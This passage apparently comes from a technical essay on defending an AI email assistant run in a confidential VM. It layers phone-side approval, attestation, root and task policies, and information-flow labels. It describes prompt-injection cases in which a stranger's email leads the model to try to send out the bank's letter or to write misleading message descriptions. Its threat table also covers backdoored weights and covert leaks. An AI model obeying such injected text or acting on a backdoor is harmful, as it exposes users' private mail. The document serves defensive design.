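Neither the host nor the agent can tamper with a check that runs on the user's phone. The phone can hold the credential for sending mail, much as Apple keeps Siri's permission prompts on the device, so that even a compromised enclave could not send anything by itself. However, no mail can be sent while the phone is off. The phone also has to show the actual recipient and text from the tool call, because a manipulated model could write a misleading description of the message.

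Network hardware, such as a switch or a network card, can restrict destinations and cap the rate at which data leaves. It keeps working even if an attacker has taken over every program in the enclave, including the policy engine, so it is useful for protecting model weights. It offers little protection in the case of the bank's letter, which is small, unreadable to the switch and going to an approved mail provider. The hardware also normally belongs to the host, so the user cannot confirm its settings.

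### The email assistant in layers

Forough and colleagues found no established framework that joins these protections end to end. The sketch below uses Omega's division of the CVM to show how the published parts could fit together for the email assistant.

The measurement covers the firmware, the operating system, the monitor, the policy engine and the code that runs the tools. This code checks the hashes of the model's weights, the system prompt and the user's fixed rules before it loads them, so nothing that can change how the rules work gets in unchecked. The early version of WhatsApp's service made the mistake of letting such inputs in unchecked. The agent and the model run at the lowest privilege level.

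The user's phone, or a key service she chooses, checks the reports of the processor and the GPU and then releases the mailbox credential. The credential goes to the code that runs the tools and never to the model, so hostile text cannot make the model reveal it. The credential expires after a day, and the phone then requests a new report. If researchers break a family of processors, the phone can refuse them from the next renewal. A software update changes the measurement, so the phone withholds the credential until the user, or an auditor she trusts, accepts the new version.

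*Trident* (2026) sensibly arranges the rules in two levels. An administrator writes a root policy that covers every task. In the paper's example, a company's agents may exchange mail with colleagues and known vendors and pay those vendors up to $5,000. A language model then writes a narrower policy for each task from the user's request. The user can approve a call that goes beyond the task's policy, but neither the user nor the agent can go beyond the root policy.

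For the email assistant, the user sets the root policy on her phone. It might allow anything derived from her bank's or doctor's messages to go only to a short list of recipients. The model that writes the task's policy receives only her authenticated request, because Progent's policies went wrong when they drew on a summary that contained a stranger's words.

Within those limits, the policy engine labels incoming mail as in the FIDES example. A message goes out without approval if it meets either the trusted-action or the permitted-flow condition. Web searches may contain only words from the user's own request. The app that shows her answers does not load images or link previews.

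Suppose the model now obeys the stranger's email and proposes to send them the bank's letter. The stranger is not on the short list, so the engine blocks the message and records the attempt in the user's log. It does this without asking her, so she can't approve the message by mistake.

The same rule blocks a harmless message telling the plumber when his payment will arrive, because that date comes from the bank's letter. She could write to him herself, or the root policy could allow a single date within the next year if a quarantined model extracts it and she approves it. Such a date carries at most log<sub>2</sub> 365 ≈ 8.5 bits, too few to encode an account number. Someone has to think of each useful exception like this and write it down.

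The remaining replies to people who have written to her need her approval. Her phone shows the exact recipient and text, and her approval covers only that message. The root policy has blocked the worst requests, so she has fewer to review and a mistaken approval does less harm.

| Threat | Enclave and attestation | Model-side safeguards | Labels and egress rules | User's approval | Residual risk |
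|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Keeps it from reading or changing mail, weights and rules | No effect | Limit what logs and totals reveal | Happens on the phone, out of the host's reach | Attacks on the hardware, forged reports, message sizes and timing, shutdown |
| Co-tenant on the same server | Blocks direct reading of memory | No effect | No effect | No effect | Leaks through timing and the processor's cache |
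| Injected text | Protects the rules from the host and, with privilege levels, from the agent | Make obedience less likely | Block forbidden recipients and flows | Catches some bad messages | False summaries, mistaken approvals, small leaks through permitted messages, disrupted work |
| Poisoned weights | Detects a swap after the user has chosen a file | Scans and tests find some backdoors | Still apply to every tool call | Catches some bad messages | A backdoor triggered by the user's own request, which acts in a trusted context |
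| Dishonest tool | Identifies audited software, best at every call | May catch hostile descriptions and replies | Limit what the tool receives; mark its replies untrusted | Covers sensitive data sent to the tool | Misuse of data the tool needs, false answers |

Multiplying the failure rates along a row assumes that the failures are independent. Suppose the model obeys 2% of hostile emails and the user is as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who let through 86.4% of the dangerous commands. On that assumption, 1.7% of the attacks succeed, so asking the user lowers the rate only slightly, from 2%. The failures may not be independent, because an email that passes for her accountant's could fool both the model and the user. The root policy does not depend on either of them being careful, but it protects only the messages that somebody remembered to put in it.
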